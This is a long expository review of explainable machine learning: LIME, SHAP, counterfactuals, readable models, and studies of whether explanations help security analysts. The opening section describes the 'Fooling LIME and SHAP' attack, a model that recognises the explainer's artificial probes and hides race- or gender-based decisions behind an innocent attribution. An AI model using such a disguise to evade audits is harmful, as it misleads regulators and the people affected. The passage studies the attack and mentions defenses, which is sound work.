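Another weakness of LIME and SHAP is that they explain a model largely from its behavior on artificial inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this to hide a model's bias. They built models that distinguished artificial cases from real ones, then based decisions on race or gender alone for the real cases and on a harmless feature for the artificial ones.

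They tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 loan applicants. The table gives the share of test cases in which a single harmless input replaced race or gender at the top of the explanation.

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. When the disguise used two harmless inputs instead of one, it worked in only 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities. The models built to fool SHAP also departed from the intended biased decision in 9% to 25% of cases, while those built to fool LIME never did.

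The model's developer carries out this attack, and a company that explains its own detector to its own analysts has little reason to deceive them. The attack also fails if the model cannot tell artificial cases from real ones, so more realistic samples should make it harder. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt at a defense. The attack matters more when a regulator or customer has to rely on explanations of someone else's model. The EU's Court of Justice requires companies to explain the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data, and a company could use such a model to hide a discriminatory procedure behind an innocent-looking attribution.

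### Disagreement and an impossibility theorem

Explanation methods can disagree even when used honestly. For the backup, LIME gave volume 0.53 and hour 0.43, SHAP gave them 0.45 and 0.35, and the gradients were 0.7 and 0.6. With many inputs, such differences can change which inputs rank highest. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that popular methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and that practitioners tended to resolve these disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb. Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is unfaithful, since they measure different things. But an analyst who sees only one set of numbers won't know whether another method would have ranked the inputs differently.

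Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the event's score and the reference score. It is linear if the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model could belong to a fairly rich family, such as neural networks, whose behavior near one event can vary without affecting their behavior elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing at predicting how the model would respond to small changes in the event.

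Suppose a detector's only input is transfer volume, and it scores a 5-gigabyte transfer at 0.1 and a 50-gigabyte transfer at 0.9. A complete attribution method that compares the two has to credit volume with the difference, 0.8. The score might drop to 0.2 at 45 gigabytes, or it might stay at 0.9 all the way down to 10. The credit is 0.8 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether a slightly smaller transfer would have raised an alert.

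The theorem describes the worst case. If a detector's scores are known to rise steadily with volume, the attribution may be a fair guide. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, because their numbers do not have to add up in the way it requires. Bilodeau and colleagues advise people to decide exactly what they want to know about the model and then run it repeatedly to find out. For example, an analyst who wants to know how the detector would score a 45-gigabyte transfer can run it on one.

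### Attacks with a known target

In anomaly detection, researchers sometimes know what caused an anomaly because they caused it themselves. The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a small working treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators (devices, such as pumps and valves, that carry out commands). Its data cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 41 attacks on particular devices. Researchers can therefore check an explanation against the devices that were attacked.

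*Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a University of Bristol system that adds SHAP, LIME and two other explanation methods to a pair of detectors for this plant. Together, the detectors caught 40 of the 41 attacks. This high detection rate is not evidence that the explanations identified the right devices.

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. They ranked the plant's devices by attribution and measured what share of the attacked devices appeared near the top. The table adds the share expected from choosing devices at random.

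| Method | In the top 3 | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.9% | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| Kernel SHAP | 5.5% | 6.4% | 13.8% |
| ShaTS, a version of SHAP for time series | 39.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% |
| The new method | 53.7% | 60.1% | 69.4% |

Kernel SHAP did no better than chance. Its top-three result never rose above 9.7% across five detectors, all of which found the attacks well, so a weak detector does not explain its poor performance.

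The new method's main innovation is its choice of reference. To measure how much one sensor contributed, it replaces that sensor's readings with readings from three normal periods in which the rest of the plant was in a similar state. If a tank is filling, for example, the replacement comes from other times when the tank was filling. This avoids many of the impossible combinations of readings produced by treating sensors as independent. The method took slightly longer than Kernel SHAP, at about 22 seconds per explanation compared with 19.

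Results varied widely around the 53.7% average. In the 36 attacks for which Mishra and colleagues give individual results, the top three included every attacked device in 17 cases, some but not all in five, and none in 14. In one attack on a water-level sensor, the method gave that sensor 95% of the total credit. But an operator who checked the top three devices after every alert would have found no attacked device in more than a third of the attacks. The top-three figure also fell to 28.7% when the detector examined 500 readings at a time instead of 50.

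A faithful attribution can still score low on this test. If an attacker opens a valve and a tank overflows, the detector may respond to the water level rather than the valve. A faithful attribution would highlight the level sensor, and the test would count it as wrong. Finding the root cause requires knowledge of how the plant works, which the detector may not contain. But for an operator who wants to know which valve to close, the failure is just as serious whether it comes from the detector or the explanation.

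### Stable explanations that are barely faithful

Developers often measure whether an explanation is stable, meaning that it changes little when the input changes slightly. Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026) warn about this measure in *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors*. Their detector looks for suspicious links in a network of messages among 1,899 accounts, and their explanations highlight the surrounding messages that mattered most to its output.

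They measured faithfulness by removing the highlighted messages, which should change the detector's answer, and by keeping only those messages, which should preserve it. The table combines the two results into one number and compares it with stability. Higher scores are better for both faithfulness and stability.

| Method | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Random highlighting | 0.201 | 0.002 |
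| Gradient times input | 0.340 | 0.405 |
| Separate search for each alert | 0.383 | 0.538 |
| Trained explainer, simpler version | 0.209 | 0.863 |
| Trained explainer, full version | 0.286 | 0.913 |

The simpler version of the trained explainer, a network that learns to produce explanations, was very stable but hardly more faithful than random highlighting. An analyst could reasonably find its consistent explanations convincing despite having almost no reason to believe them. The full version was the most stable of all but less faithful than gradient times input.

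The methods also had to identify when the suspicious pattern arose. Running a separate search for each alert took by far the most computation, but the moments it picked mattered less to the detector's answer than moments picked at random. The researchers also found an error in the detector's published code that had scrambled the order of the time steps. Until someone fixed it, any explanation of when something happened would have referred to the wrong moments.

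### Logic-based attribution in intrusion detection

A logic-based attribution is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the model's output whatever values the other inputs take. Removing any value from the set would break the guarantee. For the backup, with an alert threshold of 0.5, the set contains both the volume and the hour, because neither is enough alone. If the threshold were 0.25, the volume alone would be enough, since the score would be at least 0.3 at any hour. SHAP's credits would be 0.45 and 0.35 at either threshold.

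The guarantee makes these explanations faithful in a precise sense, and they need no reference event. But the software needs access to the model's internal structure, so analysts could not use it on a commercial detector whose internals are secret.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, compared SHAP with a logic-based method called VoTE-XAI. They trained a detector made of decision trees on three sets of data from 5G mobile networks, then explained 268 alerts that the detector had correctly raised. VoTE-XAI's explanations were shorter:

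| Data | Inputs available | Inputs in a SHAP explanation | Inputs in a VoTE-XAI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods and scans | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| Attacks on signaling | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| Attacks on the network core | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

The comparison somewhat favors VoTE-XAI, because the researchers counted every input with a positive SHAP value, however small, while an analyst would normally see only the top few. Still, the largest explanations from either method are too long to read during triage. VoTE-XAI was also faster, taking about 2 milliseconds per explanation on the first dataset, compared with about 32 for SHAP. But an alert can have hundreds of minimal explanations, and finding all of them for one type of signaling attack took about 17 hours on average.

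SHAP and VoTE-XAI often disagreed about which inputs mattered. In one type of scan, the total number of bytes appeared in about 92% of VoTE-XAI's explanations, but its average SHAP value was close to zero. However, every input that SHAP ranked highly also appeared in VoTE-XAI's explanations.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani regard this as a shortcoming of SHAP, partly because some of the inputs it neglected are known signs of an attack. That argument is about plausibility, since the detector may not have used those signs. Both methods can also be right. VoTE-XAI's guarantee has to hold for every combination of the other inputs, including ones that never occur in real traffic. An input might be necessary for the guarantee only because of those unrealistic combinations, in which case a near-zero SHAP value for that input would be justified for an actual alert.

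Both methods gave great importance to each connection's sequence number in the data on floods and scans, and this agreement may reveal a problem with the detector. The sequence number may only reflect the order in which the traffic was recorded. If so, the detector has learned a quirk of the data, as the wolf classifier did with snow. The researchers do not test this, but an analyst who noticed it would have good reason to doubt the detector's near-perfect accuracy.

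The researchers examined all 37 false alarms in the same data. The explanations mostly featured the size and shape of the traffic, and VoTE-XAI's explanations lacked the signs of scanning and connection abuse that appeared in its explanations of real attacks. The researchers suggest that analysts could use this difference to lower the priority of some alerts. The idea is promising, but it rests on 37 cases and nobody has tried it on new alerts.

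## Counterfactuals, similar cases and models that can be read directly

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For the backup alert, one would be "If this server had sent a normal amount of data, the detector would not have raised an alert." Unlike a feature attribution, it does not divide credit among the inputs, and an analyst can use it without knowing how the detector works.

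### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations for people affected by automated decisions. They showed that software can find them with the same tools that train a neural network. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the network's weights. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the event:

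minimize over x′, maximize over λ: λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual event, x′ is the altered event, f(x′) is its score and y′ is the desired score. The first term grows as f(x′) gets further from y′, and d(x, x′) grows as x′ gets further from x. The number λ sets the balance between them. In practice, the software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

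The distance they suggest is:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far input k typically lies from its median. Dividing by it makes inputs in different units, such as gigabytes and hours, comparable. This distance also favors counterfactuals that change only a few inputs, which are easier to read.

The backup scores 0.9 on the two-input detector, and the alert threshold is 0.5. The score would be 0.2 with an ordinary volume and 0.3 at an ordinary hour, so either change would cancel the alert. Both counterfactuals are true, and which one is "closest" depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the software divides each change by that input's median absolute deviation, which is 1.5 gigabytes for volume and 2 hours for time of day. Cutting the transfer from 50 gigabytes to 5 is then a distance of 45/1.5, or 30, while moving it from 3 a.m. to 8 a.m.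 is a distance of 5/2, or 2.5, so the software would report the hour. If the developer had instead counted how many inputs changed, the two counterfactuals would have tied.

Nothing in the detector makes any one of these distances the correct one, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals. Software can find them by starting the search from different random events.

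Neither answer explains what caused the event. Both describe only how the detector responds to it, so they would be just as true if a thief had sent the data. Wachter and colleagues designed the method to work without knowledge of causes in the world.

Anyone who can run the detector can easily check a counterfactual by trying the altered event. A counterfactual would also distinguish the two detectors that SHAP gave identical credits, because moving the backup to an ordinary hour cancels the alert on only one of them.

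However, a counterfactual shows only the effect of the change it describes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on it. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, but that does not show that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a smaller change to another input may have been enough to reach the target prediction.

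The closest altered event may also be impossible. A search that treats failed logins as a continuous number could report that the alert would have disappeared with half a failed login fewer. The problem is worse in images, where changes that people can barely see can make a classifier give a completely different label. Attackers find these changes by solving almost the same optimization problem as a counterfactual search. The altered image is a counterfactual, but it does not help a person understand why the classifier gave the original label.

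### Similar past cases

Software can also explain an output by showing similar past cases. Suppose the backup alert arrives with a record of a 48-gigabyte transfer from the same server at 3 a.m. three months earlier, and the record shows that an analyst closed the case as a quarterly backup. This would help more than any counterfactual, because the analyst's finding was never among the detector's inputs. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) points out that doctors and lawyers already check decisions against past cases.

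A thief sending 50 gigabytes at 3 a.m. would produce the same record. The detector doesn't record the destination, so a theft and a backup can look identical to software that compares cases by the detector's inputs. The old label may also be wrong. If the earlier analyst closed the case without checking, the label is a guess, but the explanation presents it as evidence.

Similar cases are a faithful explanation of a prediction only if the model used them to make it. The k-nearest-neighbors method finds the k most similar past events and predicts from their labels, so those events are the basis of its output. An autoencoder scores an event without looking up past cases, so any that a separate program finds afterwards are not the basis of the score, though they may be useful to the analyst.

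### Rule lists, points and additive models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a complete example of an inherently interpretable model. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
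3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like something a person made up, but an algorithm called CORELS learned it from records in Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the list that minimizes this sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Sparse decision trees, which arrange a small number of questions in branches, are built using the same kind of trade-off between error and size. Older tree-building methods choose one question at a time, and Rudin warns that they may use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate.

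A scoring system gives points for each fact and converts the total into a risk. One of Rudin's examples, which also predicts arrests, has five items. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 1 means a 50% risk, and a total of 3 means 88.1%. Doctors have long written such systems by hand, but an algorithm can search for the whole-number points that best fit the data.

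A generalized additive model (GAM) is more flexible. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve that people can plot and inspect. But a plain sum cannot reproduce the backup detector. An ordinary event scores 0.1, unusual volume adds 0.2 and an unusual hour adds 0.1, which makes 0.4, while the backup actually scored 0.9. The model needs a term for the pair:

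score = 0.1 + 0.2V + 0.1H + 0.5VH

V is 1 if the volume is unusual and 0 if it is not, and H is defined the same way for the hour. This formula is the entire detector. It shows that more than half of the backup's score, 0.5, came from the combination of unusual volume and unusual hour. SHAP splits that 0.5 evenly between the two inputs, so its credits of 0.45 and 0.35 don't show the combination's effect.

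### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a medical project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of data they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

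The project also tried a model made of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

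The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining without the asthma input, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong. For example, if pregnant women had also received especially intensive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. Someone who suspected this could have tested a network by changing the pregnancy input, but a readable model shows patterns that nobody thought to test. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but let them change the weight by hand.

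Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs. It found the asthma pattern again, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain that the original project had missed. The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no readings in that range. Every normal heart rate had been entered as 0.

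The same team tried the method on a second task, predicting which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for both.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

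The readable models matched or beat the black boxes here, but the readmission model was much harder to read. It had more than 4,000 terms, so for each of three patients, Caruana and colleagues examined only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk.

Reading a model also takes outside knowledge. The asthma curve showed that the model lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, but people who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to supply the reason. A counterfactual such as "If this patient had asthma, the predicted risk would be lower" would have been true of the model but bad medical advice.

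A model with a faulty pattern can still be right for some purposes. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the unrepaired model suits an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under normal care. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs the repaired one. The repair would probably lower the model's measured accuracy, since patients with asthma in the test data also received intensive care. The repair may also be incomplete, because other inputs, such as wheezing, could carry part of the same pattern.

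### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that organizations should stop using black-box models that need separate explanations for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. If the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, such as age or number of arrests, Rudin expects simple models to be about as accurate as complicated ones. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, for example, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

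Rudin also argues that accurate, readable models should often exist, because many models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well. The larger this set of good models, the more likely it is to include a simple one. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for any particular task, and finding one can be computationally hard.

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful to it, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users don't know which ones. Even when its outputs match the model's, it may reach them for different reasons. For example, the news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, with a simple model that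 included race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

This premise counts against explanations that imitate a whole model, but a narrower statement, such as "At an ordinary hour this transfer would have scored 0.3", can be exactly true without describing the rest of the model.

Rudin also argues that a narrow statement may still leave out too much. In one example, a map of the image regions behind the label "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so the maps did not explain why the network labelled the image a husky rather than a flute.

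Black boxes also make it hard to take account of other information. COMPAS scores do not reflect how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to adjust for that, perhaps without knowing it was left out. A published list of inputs would reveal the omission, but judges would still need to see how the score works to know how much to adjust. Rudin makes the same complaint about counterfactuals, since "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" may describe a small change for one borrower and an impossible one for another.

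Models that need more inputs are more prone to data-entry errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If people enter each one incorrectly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a rule list that needs only age, sex and prior offenses.

COMPAS and the three-rule list were about equally accurate on the Florida data, which is strong evidence against COMPAS. But Rudin acknowledges that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, so the example is a stronger argument against secrecy than against complexity.

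Companies may object that people can game a model they can read. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should be hard to raise without improving what it measures, so that people raise their credit scores by becoming more creditworthy. That reply is less convincing for intrusion detection, where a thief who learned that the limit was 20 gigabytes could avoid an alert by sending 19.

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The milder rule seems easier to defend, because it would produce the evidence needed to settle the dispute case by case.

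### How much accuracy readable models give up

DARPA had assumed a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and Rudin criticized its chart of the trade-off for showing no data. Much more data now exists, at least for models trained on tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off.

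The choice of readable model can greatly affect performance. *XNNTab* (2025) tested several models on seven datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358, a decision tree 0.932 and boosted trees 0.974. XNNTab, a neural network designed to be interpretable, scored 0.955 on the same dataset. It trailed boosted trees on six of the seven datasets, usually by a small margin.

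Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were best at predicting numbers, but no method was reliably ahead at choosing between two categories. An organization may therefore have to try several methods before it can conclude that readable models are too inaccurate. The study did not include black-box models, so it can't show how their accuracy compares with that of readable models.

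The strongest evidence that directly readable models predict less well comes from TabArena, a public ranking of methods on 51 datasets. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the October 2026 results for 99 entries, a few of which are shown in the table. The explainable boosting machine is a popular version of the additive model with pairs. The last column gives the average gap to the best method on each dataset.

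| Method | Rating | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Nearest neighbors | 993 | 29.4% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a lead of 400 points means the higher-rated method should win about 91% of comparisons. By the same formula, the explainable boosting machine should lose to LightGBM about 71% of the time and to Kumo-Tabular about 98%.

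These results suggest that Rudin was roughly right about the black boxes of 2018. The best additive model was only slightly less accurate than boosted trees, and more accurate than a random forest with default settings. But tabular foundation models, large networks trained in advance on many different tables, outperform the additive models by a much wider margin. Where they are available, choosing a readable model now usually means more errors on the test data.

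However, a benchmark keeps its data fixed, so test accuracy doesn't reflect the value of finding mistakes by reading a model, as people did with the New York grid. A model would also have scored higher on a benchmark for learning that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

Some models that count as readable are hard to read. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the curves of explainable boosting machines are often so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each pair of inputs to a simple, hill-shaped surface. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those that include pairs of inputs. There was still a trade-off between accuracy and the number of surfaces a person has to inspect.

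A short list of pixels wouldn't explain how a model classified an image, so researchers have to decide what a readable image model would look like. Rudin describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. The network adds up these similarities to reach its answer, so they are the actual calculation, and Rudin reports roughly the same accuracy as ordinary networks. But the network also learned what counts as similar, and people can't see from the comparison whether two heads match in color or shape. Rudin's own caption says only that one comparison "seems to" involve the head. *MonoQPM* (2026) observes that such models often need post-hoc analysis before people can fully understand them.

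Language models are the hardest case. One approach forces the model's predictions through named concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that this often reduces accuracy, because the concepts can leave out information the task requires. It also notes that some promising results come only from small models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds the concepts in from the start of training, so that the score for each possible next word is a sum of contributions from concepts plus an unnamed remainder. The sum gives each concept's exact contribution, but someone still has to check that the concept's name fits what it responds to.

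### A detector that reports its own counts

A larger black box can also contain readable parts. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that checks photographs of manufactured goods for structural anomalies, such as scratches, and logical anomalies, such as a bag with too few nuts. A detector that examines small patches of the image may miss the shortage because every nut in the bag looks normal.

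The detector has five components. One uses an existing image model to find and count named objects, such as screws and washers, and compares the counts with those in normal photographs. Two others respond to the overall composition of the image, and the last two to local texture. The detector divides each component's score by the 99th percentile of that component's scores on normal images, so a result above 1 is unusual. It then combines the five results:

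S = (s₁⁶ + s₂⁶ + s₃⁶ + s₄⁶ + s₅⁶)^(1/6)

The sixth power lets one strong signal dominate. To explain an alert, the detector measures how far each component exceeds 1 and compares the logical group (counting and composition) with the structural group (texture). If the logical group is stronger, the detector also reports the most unusual count, for example "label: 0 vs. 2" for a bottle that should have two labels but has none.

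The reported type of anomaly matched the true type in 73.8% of cases on average, ranging from 81.5% for breakfast boxes to 52.9% for boxes of pushpins, little better than a coin toss. Li, Yu and colleagues present this as evidence that the explanations are largely faithful, but the test compares the explanations with the actual defect in the product, not with the detector's calculation. Suppose a nut is missing, but the detector raises an alert only because of a harmless shadow. A faithful explanation would be "structural", and the test would mark it wrong because the true type is different. Explanations from a separate program that always guessed the type of defect correctly could score 100% without reflecting how the detector reached its decision.

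The figure does show that the reported type carries some information about the defect, which is useful to an inspector. The better argument for faithfulness is that the explanation reuses the scores that raised the alert, but it combines them differently. Suppose the three logical components each score 1.4 and the two structural ones score 2 and 1. If the detector adds up each group's excesses over 1, the logical group has the higher total, 1.2 to 1. The explanation raises the scores to the sixth power, so the structural group supplies about three-quarters of its total.

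The count may not have raised the alert either, because the composition components belong to the same logical group. Without the counting component, the detector's AUC for logical anomalies fell only from 0.890 to 0.856, so the other components can catch most of these anomalies. Counts can also be wrong. In one test, two normal bags with identical parts received different nut counts.

An inspector can check a reported count by looking in the bag. An engineer could test whether the count caused the alert by setting the count to its normal value, leaving the other scores unchanged, and seeing whether the total falls below the threshold.

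## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

An explanation can be faithful and easy to read without changing what an analyst does about an alert, so researchers have to test on people whether explanations improve decisions. The result depends heavily on the comparison they choose. Suppose one group of analysts judges alerts alone, a second also sees a model's prediction of whether each alert is a real attack, and a third sees the prediction with an explanation. If the analysts with explanations do better than those working alone, the prediction may account for all of the improvement. Comparing them with the analysts who saw only the prediction isolates the effect of the explanation.

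### The gain over a prediction alone

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants made decisions that were either right or wrong, and different people took part under each condition. Haag expressed the results in standard deviations:

effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy in the comparison group) / standard deviation of accuracy

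The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary around the average, so dividing an effect by it puts results from easy and hard tasks on the same scale. The 95% interval is roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

| People with a prediction and an explanation, compared with | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with the prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
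| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 would mean about five more correct decisions per hundred, and 0.09 would mean about one more. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person with no help about 64% of the time. They would outscore a randomly chosen person who saw only the prediction about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected if explanations made no difference.

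The small gain may be an overestimate, because studies at higher risk of bias reported larger benefits. A study is at risk of bias if flaws in how researchers ran or reported it, such as dropping participants after assigning them to groups, could have distorted the result. In the 17 studies at low risk, the gain over predictions alone was too small to distinguish from zero. Only four studies were at high risk, but leaving them out made the overall gain statistically insignificant, at 0.07.

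The type of explanation made no significant difference. Only feature attributions had a gain clearly above zero, but the intervals for all three types overlap widely, so this does not show that attributions are better than the others. These averages are therefore little help in choosing between an attribution and a counterfactual for the backup alert.

An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles reached a similar result. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that explanations gave a gain of 0.07 over predictions alone, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. They also estimated that the true effect in a new setting would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. An explanation might therefore help a great deal with one task and do real harm with another, even though the average effect is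 near zero.

Accuracy on this kind of task also leaves out much of an analyst's work. It counts every mistake equally, although missing a theft usually does far more harm than investigating a backup. Participants in these experiments mostly chose an answer from the information in front of them. An analyst can also look up the backup schedule or call the server's owner, and an explanation might help by suggesting where to look. Haag's figures exclude the time people took, what they learned for later cases and whether they could defend their decisions to someone else. An explanation that halved the time per alert without changing accuracy would be valuable to a busy security team.

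Few papers measure how explanations affect decisions. Haag searched specifically for user studies and found 444 reports that seemed relevant enough to read in full. Of these, 101 did not measure how well people performed the task, and another 82 had no suitable control group. Only 27 met all the requirements.

### When people and AI do worse together

On average, a person working with an AI system doesn't outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, though this should be possible if the two make different mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

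One set of experiments that they cite shows how this can happen. The same design produced opposite results on two tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people overruled the AI often enough to score four points lower than if they had accepted all its answers. On the birds, they scored nine points higher with the AI than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, people working with the AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

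People were worst at deciding when to overrule a model on tasks where it outperformed them. Organizations mostly adopt a model because it outperforms their staff, so this is a problem for the usual argument that explanations let people catch a model's mistakes.

Explanations made no significant difference in this analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to them. Haag's evidence is stronger here because it comes from comparing people with and without explanations on the same task. Vaccaro's team compared experiments that included explanations with others that did not, and those experiments also differed in many other ways.

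*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. The same caution applies to this result, because the AI systems that gave explanations may have been better at the tasks, and the analysis did not compare them with the same systems giving answers alone.

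### Feedback on right and wrong answers

People can hardly learn when to trust an explanation if they never find out which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had given participants this feedback. In a typical experiment, people had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and were not told the correct answers.

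The table compares people working with AI against whichever of the two performs better alone, so a positive number means the combination did better.

| | Effect | 95% interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies, with feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 | 98 |
| All studies, without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 | 272 |
| AI explanations, with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
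| AI explanations, without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |

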